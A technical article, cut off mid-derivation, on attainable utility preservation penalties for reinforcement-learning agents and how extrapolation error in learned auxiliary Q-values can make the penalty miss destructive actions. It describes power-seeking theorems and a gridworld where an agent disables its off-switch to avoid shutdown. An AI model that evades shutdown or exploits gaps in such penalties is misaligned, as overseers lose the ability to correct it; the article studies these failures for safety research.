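# Extrapolation error in the auxiliary Q-functions used to penalize an agent's impact and power

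## The penalty and the learned values behind it

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent earns reward for its task and loses some whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In all but small environments, the agent cannot compute this ability exactly, so it estimates it with learned functions called auxiliary Q-functions. The estimates are reliable near the situations the agent met while learning them but may be far off elsewhere, and an agent trained against the penalty can end up in unfamiliar situations. The penalty may then be much too low, leaving a destructive action unpenalized, or much too high, blocking a harmless one.

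### States, actions and values

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper that introduced AUP, uses a robotic factory assistant as its running example, and the same robot can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the crates are, and whether the conveyor belt is running. An *action* is a move the robot can make, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. After every action, the environment enters a new state and the robot receives a number, the *reward*, from a *reward function* that the designers wrote, perhaps 1 for each assembled widget and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

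Later rewards usually count for less because a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.996, the default in the small gridworlds where Turner and colleagues first tested AUP, a reward 173 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

The *optimal value* of a state $s$ for a reward function $R$, written $V_R^*(s)$, is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from $s$. The AUP papers also call it the *attainable utility* of $R$ at $s$. The *Q-function* $Q_R^*(s,a)$ gives the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then acting optimally for $R$. For example, when a robot is beside a fragile machine, its state has a single optimal value, but going round the machine, driving into it and standing still each have a separate Q-value.

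Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. In the simplest version the program keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $R(s,a)$ and lands in state $s'$, the program moves the entry towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Suppose the entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the entry moves halfway there, from 4 to 4.75. The target depends on another entry from the same table, which is also an estimate. Updating one estimate using another is called *bootstrapping*.

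An agent can learn Q-values for a goal without pursuing it. One step of experience can update the Q-tables for thirty different reward functions at once, and the gridworld version of AUP learns its auxiliary values this way.

### What the penalty is for

Designers rarely write down everything they care about. The widget reward has no term for spilled paint, broken equipment or injured workers, so a policy that maximizes it may cause any of these if that saves a few steps. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it for the next round after seeing what went wrong. Going to the wrong place wastes one round, but wrecking an expensive machine also hurts every later round, because the robot can no longer do well even on a corrected reward function. The agent should therefore stay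 able to optimize the correct reward function even before anyone has written it.

AUP assumes that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to be correlated. Spilled paint sets back every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine sets back every goal that involves the widgets it makes. The correct goal is unknown but probably among those affected, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue more or less arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. AUP calls these arbitrary goals *auxiliary reward functions*. They play no part in the task and serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve.

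The evidence for the bet is encouraging but patchy. In a gridworld where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions were enough to stop it from doing so. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got good results with just one in SafeLife, a far larger grid game built on Conway's Game of Life. Four or eight did worse, whereas using more had helped in the gridworld, and they had no explanation for the difference.

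Ability across many goals is also a reasonable measure of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power in this sense, and a person in restraints has little of it. Optimal value measures how well an agent could do on one goal, so its average over many goals measures how much the agent could do in general. For reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, their definition is

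$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't control. The factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In one of the paper's examples, every state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. At a dead end, where the agent must stay forever, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. At a state where the agent can stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. POWER depends on $\mathcal{D}$. For example, a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end maximal POWER.

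The paper's main theorem is that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be destroyed or shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. So an agent with a badly written reward function may destroy options that people wanted to keep, and it may gain control that nobody asked it to have, for instance by hiding from the person who has come to switch it off. AUP addresses both risks but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) is the doctoral thesis that collects this work. In it, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

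### Two forms of the penalized reward

The designers choose $n$ auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, each with its own auxiliary Q-function $Q_i$. The symbol ∅ stands for the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing. The AUP penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Each term measures how much the action changes the agent's prospects on one auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Because the formula sums absolute values, a gain on one goal cannot cancel a loss on another. The penalty therefore applies to some changes that leave average power unchanged. For example, a robot that crosses the hall gets nearer to some goals and further from others, and both changes add to the penalty. In the gridworlds, the penalty for movement became substantial when the discount factor was low, because the auxiliary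 Q-values then depended mostly on the robot's immediate surroundings.

The gridworld papers subtract the penalty from the task reward after dividing it by a normalizing term:

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda \cdot \text{PENALTY} / \text{SCALE}, \qquad \text{SCALE} = Q_1(s,\varnothing) + \dots + Q_n(s,\varnothing)$$

All the terms are for the same state $s$ and action $a$. $R$ is the task reward, and λ, which is zero or more, sets how heavily the penalty weighs. SCALE is the total that the agent could still attain across all the auxiliary goals after one step of doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards must be positive so that this total stays above zero. Dividing PENALTY by SCALE removes the units, because doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both. The division also gives λ a fairly concrete meaning. In most of the gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and every auxiliary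 Q-value is zero after that. PENALTY therefore equals SCALE on the final step, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but it is negative at any λ above 1, so the agent never finishes.

For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues dropped SCALE and took an average:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

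The symbols mean the same as before, but λ now has to account for the scale of the auxiliary rewards, since nothing else in the formula does. The default SafeLife runs raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became large. If λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. In a sweep over final values of λ, the agent was more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values. Under either formula, the *penalized policy* is the policy that training or planning produces when the agent maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$ instead of $R$.

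### Doing nothing as the baseline

At every step, both formulas compare acting with doing nothing from the current state, which is called the *stepwise inaction baseline*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small examples to show the problems with more obvious baselines.

One possible baseline for the present state is the state in which the agent started. But the world changes by itself, so this baseline gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a sushi restaurant example, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it off the belt because eating it is irreversible. Another possible baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own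 work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, each action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Rescuing the vase therefore incurs a penalty at the moment of rescue and none afterwards. The baseline requires a no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as the agent being off for that step, and some environments have no such action.

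A second design choice is what kind of change to penalize. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, penalizes only decreases in the agent's ability to reach states. AUP also penalizes increases, even though a robot getting better at the correct goal is not a problem in itself, because otherwise the robot could avoid shutdown without penalty. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off. If it does nothing, it will be deactivated and able to attain almost nothing on any goal, so hiding in the factory *raises* its auxiliary Q-values relative to the no-op. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Correction, where the episode ends unless the agent disables its off-switch within two steps. A version of AUP that penalized only decreases disabled the switch, while the full version did not.

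*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's difference $Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ but penalizes only harmful effects. This is sensible if the concern is damage, but it gives up the part of AUP that penalizes gains in power.

The Correction gridworld also exposed a weakness in comparing only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the robot is running. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch on the first step has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing on that step has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because a Q-value measures the return from acting optimally afterwards, which here means disabling the switch one step later. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The paper's remedy is to use a model of the environment to simulate both branches with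 further no-ops, up to the ninth time step, and compare the auxiliary Q-values at the ends. The full version of AUP, which plans with such a model, passed Correction at the default λ, while the model-free version, which makes only the one-step comparison, failed.

### Learned values in place of optimal ones

That failure would occur even if every Q-value were exact, but in practice the learned values contain errors. The SafeLife definition of AUP uses the optimal Q-functions $Q_i^*$, which the agent does not have, and Turner and colleagues describe the learned $Q_i$ as "a stand-in" for them.

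The penalty contains $2n$ Q-values, two for each of the $n$ auxiliary goals. If every learned Q-value is within ε/(2n) of its optimal value, the penalty is within ε of the correct one for every state and action. The gridworld experiments use thirty auxiliary functions, so Q-values accurate to within 1/60 guarantee a penalty accurate to within 1. Turner and colleagues use this bound to prove that the learned penalty converges to the correct one with probability 1.

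The proof, though, assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Training runs are finite, but the gridworlds had only dozens of states, and an agent can cover most of them in a few thousand episodes. SafeLife has billions of states, and a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

The *support* of the training data is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the data contain. An *unseen state* is a state outside the support, such as the paint store for a robot trained only in the assembly hall. An *unseen action* is one that the agent never tried in a state that is itself in the support, as when the robot has passed the fuse box many times but never pulled the lever. The difference matters because the penalty compares $Q_i(s,a)$ with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. For an unseen action, the data may determine $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$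 quite well while $Q_i(s,a)$ is a guess. In an unseen state, both are guesses. In an environment as large as SafeLife, hardly any exact state comes up twice, so "unseen" is a matter of how little a new state resembles the old ones.

Error caused by missing data is called *extrapolation error*, and neither formula guards against it. A table entry outside the support of the data keeps its initial value. A neural network outputs a value for the unvisited paint store just as it does for the assembly hall, and that value enters $R_{\text{AUP}}$ with the same weight as one learned from a million steps of experience.

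## What the published agents' auxiliary values were trained on

The AUP penalty's reliability in a given state depends on the experience used to train the auxiliary Q-functions, which differed greatly between the two main AUP experiments. The gridworld agent kept updating its auxiliary values while it learned the penalized task, in environments small enough to explore almost completely. In SafeLife, the researchers trained the auxiliary values first and froze them, then trained the penalized policy for almost four times as long.

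### Thirty tables in a small grid

The gridworld agent has five actions, four moves and a no-op, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew thirty auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the remaining 2,000, it took a random action with probability 0.2 and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated penalized return. Experience from both phases updated the auxiliary tables.

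The random phase lasts at most 80,000 steps. A grid with 60 states has 300 state-action pairs, so an even spread would give each pair more than 250 visits. The actual spread is uneven, but with so few pairs, an agent acting at random will still try nearly all of them. It will also cause the side effects that the penalty should prevent. In Options, the gridworld with the crate, some of the 4,000 random episodes will leave the crate stuck in the corner, and the agent will spend the rest of each such episode learning what it can still attain. The tables therefore contain values learned from the damage itself, which a factory robot could not learn in the same way because its owner would not let it wreck a machine hundreds of times.

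The Q-learning target also helps because it uses the best next action whatever the agent does next, so the tables can reach optimal values even when the agent acts randomly. During the last 2,000 episodes, the agent also collects data close to the penalized policy's route. If that policy moves towards a state with little data, the agent gains experience there and the tables improve.

Even after the robot has visited every pair, its values can be inaccurate because each entry may need many updates. Suppose the robot does nothing in a state with an auxiliary reward of 1. The table entry for doing nothing there starts at 0, and each update replaces it with its target. At γ = 0.996, the correct value is 250, and the entry needs about 575 updates to get within 10% of it. At γ = 0.999, it needs about 2,300. In Turner and colleagues' experiments on Options, a γ of about 0.996 worked best. Performance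 fell as γ approached 1, which they attribute to the auxiliary Q-values needing more samples.

The convergence proof requires unlimited visits to every state-action pair because, with bootstrapped targets, a finite number generally leaves some error. It also assumes that exploration becomes greedier over time and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. At γ = 0.996, the proof places the penalized Q-values within 1 of their limit only once the penalized reward is within 0.002 of its own limit in every state, because a small error in reward can recur at every later step. If the agent stops trying some action in some state, the Q-value for that pair keeps whatever error it had, and the theorem no longer applies.

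In these conditions, the model-free agent finished the task without the side effect in four of the five gridworlds and failed only Correction, the one with the off-switch. An ordinary Q-learner pushed the crate into the corner in Options and bumped into a pacing human in Damage. The full version of AUP got the best outcome in all five. Its planner had a perfect model of the environment but used the model-free agent's learned auxiliary Q-values at the end of each simulated branch. The planner could therefore predict exactly which state an action would lead to, but its estimate of what the agent could attain from there still came from the learned table.

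Turner and colleagues also suggest a use for AUP outside the grid. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with the factory's equipment, saving the Q-function from each job. They could then deploy an AUP agent with "a more ambitious primary objective" and use the saved Q-functions as its auxiliary Q-functions. The agent would be penalized for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with equipment, without anyone having to list these side effects.

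This proposal is attractive because the auxiliary goals would be things people care about, but it would also have the widest gap in training data coverage. The vase Q-function would come from an agent that spent its time carrying vases around a working hall. If the ambitious objective were to rebuild the hall, the robot might take down a wall or cut the power, and the vase data would have no examples of how either affects the vases. Turner and colleagues expect the agent to be sensitive to every event relevant to an auxiliary objective once it has the Q-function. That holds for an exact Q-function, but a learned one is reliable only for events like those in its training data.

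### The SafeLife benchmark

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a family of grid levels in which side effects are plentiful and hard to predict. The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns reward for live cells on blue squares in creation tasks, whose names begin with "append", and for clearing red cells in removal tasks, whose names begin with "prune".

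Many levels also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. They are often fragile, and an agent that cuts through one can set off a chain of births and deaths that continues long after it leaves. Some levels also have spawners, which create yellow cells at random. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those the level would have contained if the agent had never acted. In the version Turner and colleagues used, a perfect score is zero and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. The agent never receives this score during training, so it can't learn from it to protect green cells.

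Wainwright and Eckersley use a program to generate training levels and keep 100 fixed levels of each type for testing. They do this because they worry about "safety by overfitting", where an agent behaves safely only on the levels it was trained on.

### From random exploration to a frozen network

SafeLife has too many states for an agent to learn the Q-function of a reward that gives each state its own random value. Turner and colleagues needed an auxiliary reward with enough structure for a neural network to learn, so they derived one from the game screen.

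For the first 100,000 steps, the agent took uniformly random actions, with the steps divided equally among the training levels (12,500 each for the default eight levels). The screens from this phase were used to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder tries to rebuild it. The encoder compressed each screen to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose this number for its meaning, so an agent that maximizes it steers towards whatever screens the encoder happens to score highly.

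In a second round of training, which lasted the next million steps, an agent learned to maximize this reward. Turner and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gathers experience with the current policy and then shifts the policy slightly towards actions that turned out better than expected. PPO normally learns the value of each state, but they modified it to learn a Q-function, which gives a value for each action in a state.

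They then froze the Q-network and trained a new PPO agent on the penalized reward for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ. None of this experience changed the auxiliary values, so if the penalized policy moved to a part of the level where the Q-network was wrong, repeated visits did not correct the error.

In this procedure, random exploration trained only the encoder. The auxiliary Q-network learned from the states that a reward-seeking policy visited, and these probably became less varied over the million steps as the policy settled on actions that earned reward. PPO usually includes a bonus for varied actions. The weight on this bonus was 0.01 for the auxiliary agent, whose policy supplied the Q-network's data, and 0.1 for the penalized agent, which used the Q-network. Training therefore encouraged more variety in the penalized agent's policy.

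This problem is more serious for the no-op, because the penalty for every other action depends on $Q(s,\varnothing)$. SafeLife has nine actions: the agent can move in four directions, add or remove a cell in four directions, or do nothing. The Q-network received direct evidence about doing nothing only where the auxiliary policy chose it. Elsewhere, its estimates were extrapolated from other states or other actions. A policy choosing uniformly would do nothing on about 111,000 of the million steps, and one that learned to do nothing 1% of the time would do so on 10,000. Turner and colleagues don't report the actual count.

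The auxiliary values also differ from those in the gridworlds in what they estimate. Q-learning estimates the return from acting optimally after the first action, which is what the AUP penalty is supposed to measure, whereas PPO estimates the return from following the current policy. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to move crates upstairs, and the auxiliary policy has only learned to carry them up the stairs one at a time. Destroying the goods lift would greatly reduce the attainable utility of this goal. But because the policy never uses the lift, the penalty for destroying it would be zero, even if the policy's return were estimated perfectly. This error comes from a weak auxiliary policy, and more data about the same policy would not fix it.

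The SafeLife runs also used a lower discount factor than the gridworlds, 0.97 instead of 0.996. Wainwright and Eckersley had settled on this value because it made the basic task learnable. A reward 23 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away counts about 5%. Green patterns can take a long time to fall apart, in which case the auxiliary values give little weight to the final result.

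The gradual rise in λ also affects where the penalty has to be accurate. While λ is small, the task reward almost entirely determines where the policy goes. By the time the penalty has much influence, the policy is already visiting states that the task rewards, such as those with half-built patterns on the blue squares. The auxiliary policy was not specifically trained to build anything there.

Freezing the network helped by giving the penalized agent a fixed reward function to train against. Turner and colleagues also recognized the drawback. They suggest that off-policy learning, which can estimate one policy's values from another policy's data, might allow the auxiliary and penalized training to run at the same time. They also suggest that the agent could learn each action's advantage over inaction directly.

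### Results on the four tasks

Turner and colleagues mainly compared their method with PPO trained on the task reward alone. They generated four sets of eight levels for each task and ran up to five random seeds on each set. They tuned the settings on append-still-easy and then used them on the other tasks.

| Task | Difference from append-still-easy | AUP side effects relative to PPO | AUP task reward |
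|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | – | 27.8% | Above PPO |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells instead of creating patterns | About 75% | Similar to PPO |
| append-still | More green cells | 63% | Below PPO |
| append-spawn | Random spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO |

These results are good, especially the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had penalized PPO agents for every cell that differed from its starting state, and found that the penalty almost always reduced performance. Turner and colleagues included a similar penalty in their comparison. This penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still but earned less reward, and on append-spawn, where cells constantly change by themselves, it usually earned no reward.

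On append-still, AUP's episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO, even after an extra million steps of training. On append-spawn, AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's. Append-spawn was also the only task with a different training schedule, in which the agents first trained on append-still-easy and then moved to the levels with spawners. The AUP encoder and Q-network trained on levels from both tasks. In Turner and colleagues' public summary, Turner asks why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks easier. Training the auxiliary values on a wider range of levels might be part of the answer, but nobody has tested this.

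These percentages vary between experiments. In a separate test of different settings, the default version of AUP on append-still-easy earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, but in the main comparison it caused only 27.8% of them. The two side-effect figures are averages over different sets of runs, and the learning curves for individual sets of levels vary a lot.

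The main limit on what the results can show about extrapolation error is that Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, the same eight on which the Q-network had trained for about 125,000 steps each. This is close to the best case for the training data's coverage of the test states. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), another SafeLife study, reports side effects on test environments that differ from the training ones. Its results don't show how AUP would perform on new levels, because it trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, which AUP never uses.

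Low side effects also don't show that the auxiliary values were accurate. The no-op never incurs a penalty, so even a badly wrong network may encourage an agent to do less, which will often mean it breaks less. AUP learned the task faster than PPO once penalized training began, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might also be acting as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to guide learning towards the task. A variant of AUP replaced the encoder with a random projection of the screen, which presumably made the auxiliary reward less informative. This variant made little difference to side effects on prune-still-easy but cut them by 48% on append-spawn. Either the values in these runs were good enough for the penalty to work as intended, or part of the benefit came from something else.

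### More levels, less data per level

Turner and colleagues' sweep over the number of training levels comes closest to testing coverage. On append-still-easy, they trained with 8, 16 and 32 levels, and then with an unlimited supply, using a new level for every episode. Auxiliary training stayed at a million steps, so each level got about 125,000 steps when there were 8 levels and about 31,000 when there were 32. With an unlimited supply, the penalized policy acted in levels the Q-network had never been trained on, so the penalty depended entirely on how well the network generalized.

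Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but at every number of levels, even the worst AUP configuration had fewer side effects than PPO. Even with unlimited levels, an encoder that output 16 numbers instead of one could reduce side effects substantially without reducing reward. These results are the best available evidence that the auxiliary values carry over to new levels at all, and they count against the view that a frozen Q-network is useless outside its training data. However, all of these levels came from the same generator, so they resembled one another far more than a vase-handling job resembles rebuilding a factory.

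Why side effects rose is much harder to say. At least three things change as levels are added:

- The encoder has to describe more levels in the same few numbers, so the auxiliary reward itself may become less meaningful.
- The Q-network has less data per level, so its estimates may become less accurate.
- The penalized policy has to cope with more levels, so it may behave worse even with a perfect penalty.

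Only the middle one is extrapolation error in the auxiliary Q-function. The sweep changes all three together.

In the reviews that NeurIPS published alongside the paper, one reviewer questioned a claim in the version Turner and colleagues submitted, that PPO generalized poorly as the number of levels grew. The reviewer pointed out that PPO without the penalty showed no significant increase in side effects or loss of reward over the same range. This is a strong objection, because if the policy's own difficulty with new levels were the whole explanation, unpenalized PPO should have done worse too. The comparison suggests that something about the penalty got worse, but it doesn't show whether the encoder was poor or the Q-network was inaccurate, and it doesn't rule out that the penalized reward is simply harder to optimize over many levels.

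When the encoder output a single number, the agent's task reward fell as the number of levels increased. In the published version, Turner and colleagues speculate that one number may be too little to describe so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and its Q-function harder to learn.

Turner and colleagues tried encoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 outputs, combining multiple outputs into one reward with random weights. For most numbers of levels, side effects increased with the number of outputs, although more outputs should have helped. They attribute this to the richer rewards being harder to learn, which presumably led to a poor auxiliary Q-function. Another reviewer objected that the sweep can't be interpreted, because it doesn't separate the effect of a richer auxiliary reward from the effect of approximating its Q-function badly. If Turner and colleagues are right, though,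 the sweep is a rare case in which error in the auxiliary values visibly made an AUP agent less safe.

The sweep over the number of auxiliary reward functions has a similar problem. Each function had its own network and its own million steps, so using eight did not reduce the data for each, but it meant averaging eight learned penalties, any of which could be poor. Turner and colleagues say progress here depends on better ways to interpret what the auxiliary Q-networks have learned.

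None of the sweeps varied the amount of exploration used to train the encoder, how long the Q-network trained, or how often the auxiliary policy chose the no-op. A third reviewer asked how more or less exploration would affect the auxiliary rewards, but the paper doesn't test this. The reviewer who doubted the explanation about PPO also warned that a long period of random exploration may be impractical in realistic environments. In a factory, for example, a robot would act on the equipment at random before it had a penalty to restrain it.

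According to the conference's summary of the reviews of Turner and colleagues' paper, the reviewers still generally agreed that the empirical results were significant and novel. But the most enthusiastic reviewer recommended reading them as a proof of concept that AUP can scale up, not as a thorough evaluation. That seems right for the penalty as a whole, and even more so for the accuracy of the auxiliary Q-values used to compute it.

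### Comparing the values with actual returns

A simulator makes the missing measurement fairly easy. An evaluator can start from a state on the penalized policy's path, take the action that the policy chose, let the auxiliary policy act for 150 steps, and add up the discounted auxiliary reward. At γ = 0.97, rewards after 150 steps have only about 1% of their full weight. The evaluator repeats the run enough times to average out chance, then does the same with the no-op as the first action. The evaluator can then compare the two averages with the Q-network's outputs for the same state, and their difference with the penalty that the agent received.

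This would measure how well the frozen network predicts the auxiliary policy's returns in the states where the penalty uses it, but not how far that policy falls short of the optimum. To estimate that gap, researchers could train a stronger auxiliary agent from the same states and see how much more reward it collects.

Turner and colleagues report no such comparison. They plot the auxiliary reward the auxiliary agent collected during training. Each encoder has its own scale, so only the slopes of these curves are informative. A rising curve shows that the policy was getting better at its goal, but the Q-network's estimates could still be wrong for actions the policy rarely took and states it never reached.

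There seems to have been no direct replication of the SafeLife experiment, and no measurement of this kind, in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, which does not use a frozen network. Its agent crosses a small grid containing vats it can smash, and it updates auxiliary Q-functions for random rewards from every step it takes while learning the penalized task. In the simplest level, about 4% of the vats survived when the agent trained on task reward alone, and over 99% survived when it also trained with a penalty for harmful side effects.

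Because the agent updates its auxiliary values during penalized training, it learns them from the states that the penalized policy visits, as in the original gridworlds. But unlike Q-learning, its update rule replaces an entry only when the new target is higher, so entries never fall. If an action leads to a return of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, Q-learning with a shrinking learning rate approaches the correct value of 1, while this rule stays at 10 after the first lucky outcome. The agent also stores each penalized reward in memory when it acts, so later changes to the auxiliary values do not correct the penalties already stored. Neither problem necessarily matters in a small grid where actions have predictable results. The paper reports how many vats survived and how many people the agent rescued, but does not compare the auxiliary Q-values with the returns they estimate.

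## How learned values go wrong where data are missing

A learning agent can badly misjudge the value of an action it has never tried, and its learning rule can then spread the error to its estimates for actions it has tried often. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). They were studying offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather new experience. The SafeLife Q-network similarly could not learn from new experience once Turner and colleagues had frozen it.

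Fujimoto and colleagues give three causes, which the factory robot can illustrate:

- *Absent data.* The robot has never pulled the lever in the switch room or done anything like it, so its estimate for pulling it can be arbitrarily wrong.
- *Model bias.* The goods lift jams one time in ten, but the robot has used it only twice and it worked both times. Judging by the dataset, the lift never jams.
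- *Training mismatch.* Training minimizes the average error over the dataset. If 10,000 recorded steps are in the hall and 50 are on the stairs, the network will mostly fit the hall, even if the policy it is evaluating mostly uses the stairs.

Designers can reduce the mismatch by giving rare steps more weight in training, but no weighting helps with steps that the dataset doesn't contain.

### How one untried action spreads

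Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stack crates and γ is 0.9. In the log of its past work, the robot goes from the hall into a corridor, and from there into the switch room, hundreds of times. In the switch room it has only stood still or walked out, and the better of those two actions has a value of 4. The lever in the room cuts the power to the crane. Pulling it would leave the robot unable to stack anything, so the correct value of that action is 0. Nobody has pulled the lever, but the network still outputs a value for pulling it, say 10.

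The learning program now updates the value of entering the switch room from the corridor. The step itself earns no reward, and the Q-learning target uses the highest value in the next state:

$$0 + 0.9 \times \max(4, 10) = 9$$

The correct target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. When the program then updates the step from the hall into the corridor, it uses the new estimate and gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of the correct 3.24. The log covers both steps very well, but more data about them only brings the estimates closer to the wrong targets. Discounting shrinks the error slowly, and at SafeLife's γ of 0.97, more than half of it would remain 20 steps back.

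If the network had output −10 for the lever, that value would not have affected the maximum. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximization selects the optimistic errors and bootstrapping then spreads them. This is more likely when a state has several untried actions. For example, suppose there are five, and each guess is equally likely to fall above or below the best known value. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one falls above is 31 in 32. So even if the network's errors average out to zero, the values that Q-learning builds from them tend to be too high.

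In a table, the lever's entry stays at 10, which limits the damage. In a neural network, raising one value also raises others that the network represents similarly. If the output for pulling the lever is always 20% higher than the output for entering the room, each round of updates multiplies both by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the values grow without limit.

An agent that is still gathering experience can recover from this. If it overrates the lever, it will eventually pull it, discover that it can no longer stack crates, and lower the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful for such an agent, since they lead it to places it knows little about. An offline agent never gets this correction, and an AUP agent may not either. The AUP agent is pursuing its task, not the auxiliary goal, so overrating the lever for crate-stacking gives it no particular reason to pull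 it.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

For values stored in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues worked out exactly what Q-learning learns from a fixed dataset. They construct a second environment, the batch decision process, out of the dataset. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the dataset shows action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that the action led to state $s'$. In the batch decision process, the probability of reaching $s'$ is simply the observed frequency:

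$$\hat{p}(s'|s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

A state-action pair that never occurs in the dataset has no transition frequencies, so the model estimated from the dataset includes a special terminal state for such pairs. Taking the untried action always leads to that state, gives a reward equal to the pair's Q-value in the table before training, and ends the episode.

Their first theorem is that Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal values of this constructed environment. Drawing recorded steps at random from the dataset is the same as drawing them from an environment whose transitions have the dataset's frequencies, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies. A state-action pair missing from the dataset is never updated, so it keeps its initial value, which equals the reward this environment gives for moving to the terminal state.

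Longer training on the same data therefore gives a more exact solution to the wrong problem, because the value of an untried action stays at the number the programmer chose to start the table with. If the table starts at 0, the robot's values are computed as if every untried action ended the episode with no reward. This happens to be right for the lever, but it would be badly wrong for an unopened door to a second crate store. If the table starts at 10, the values are computed as if the lever and the door each gave a reward of 10.

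Fujimoto and colleagues also give an exact expression for the error. Let $\epsilon(s,a)$ be the true Q-value of a pair under some policy minus its Q-value in the batch decision process. Write $p$ for the true transition probabilities, $r$ for the reward on the step, $\hat{V}(s')$ for the value of following the policy from $s'$ in the batch decision process, and $\bar{\epsilon}(s')$ for the average error over the actions that the policy takes in $s'$. Then

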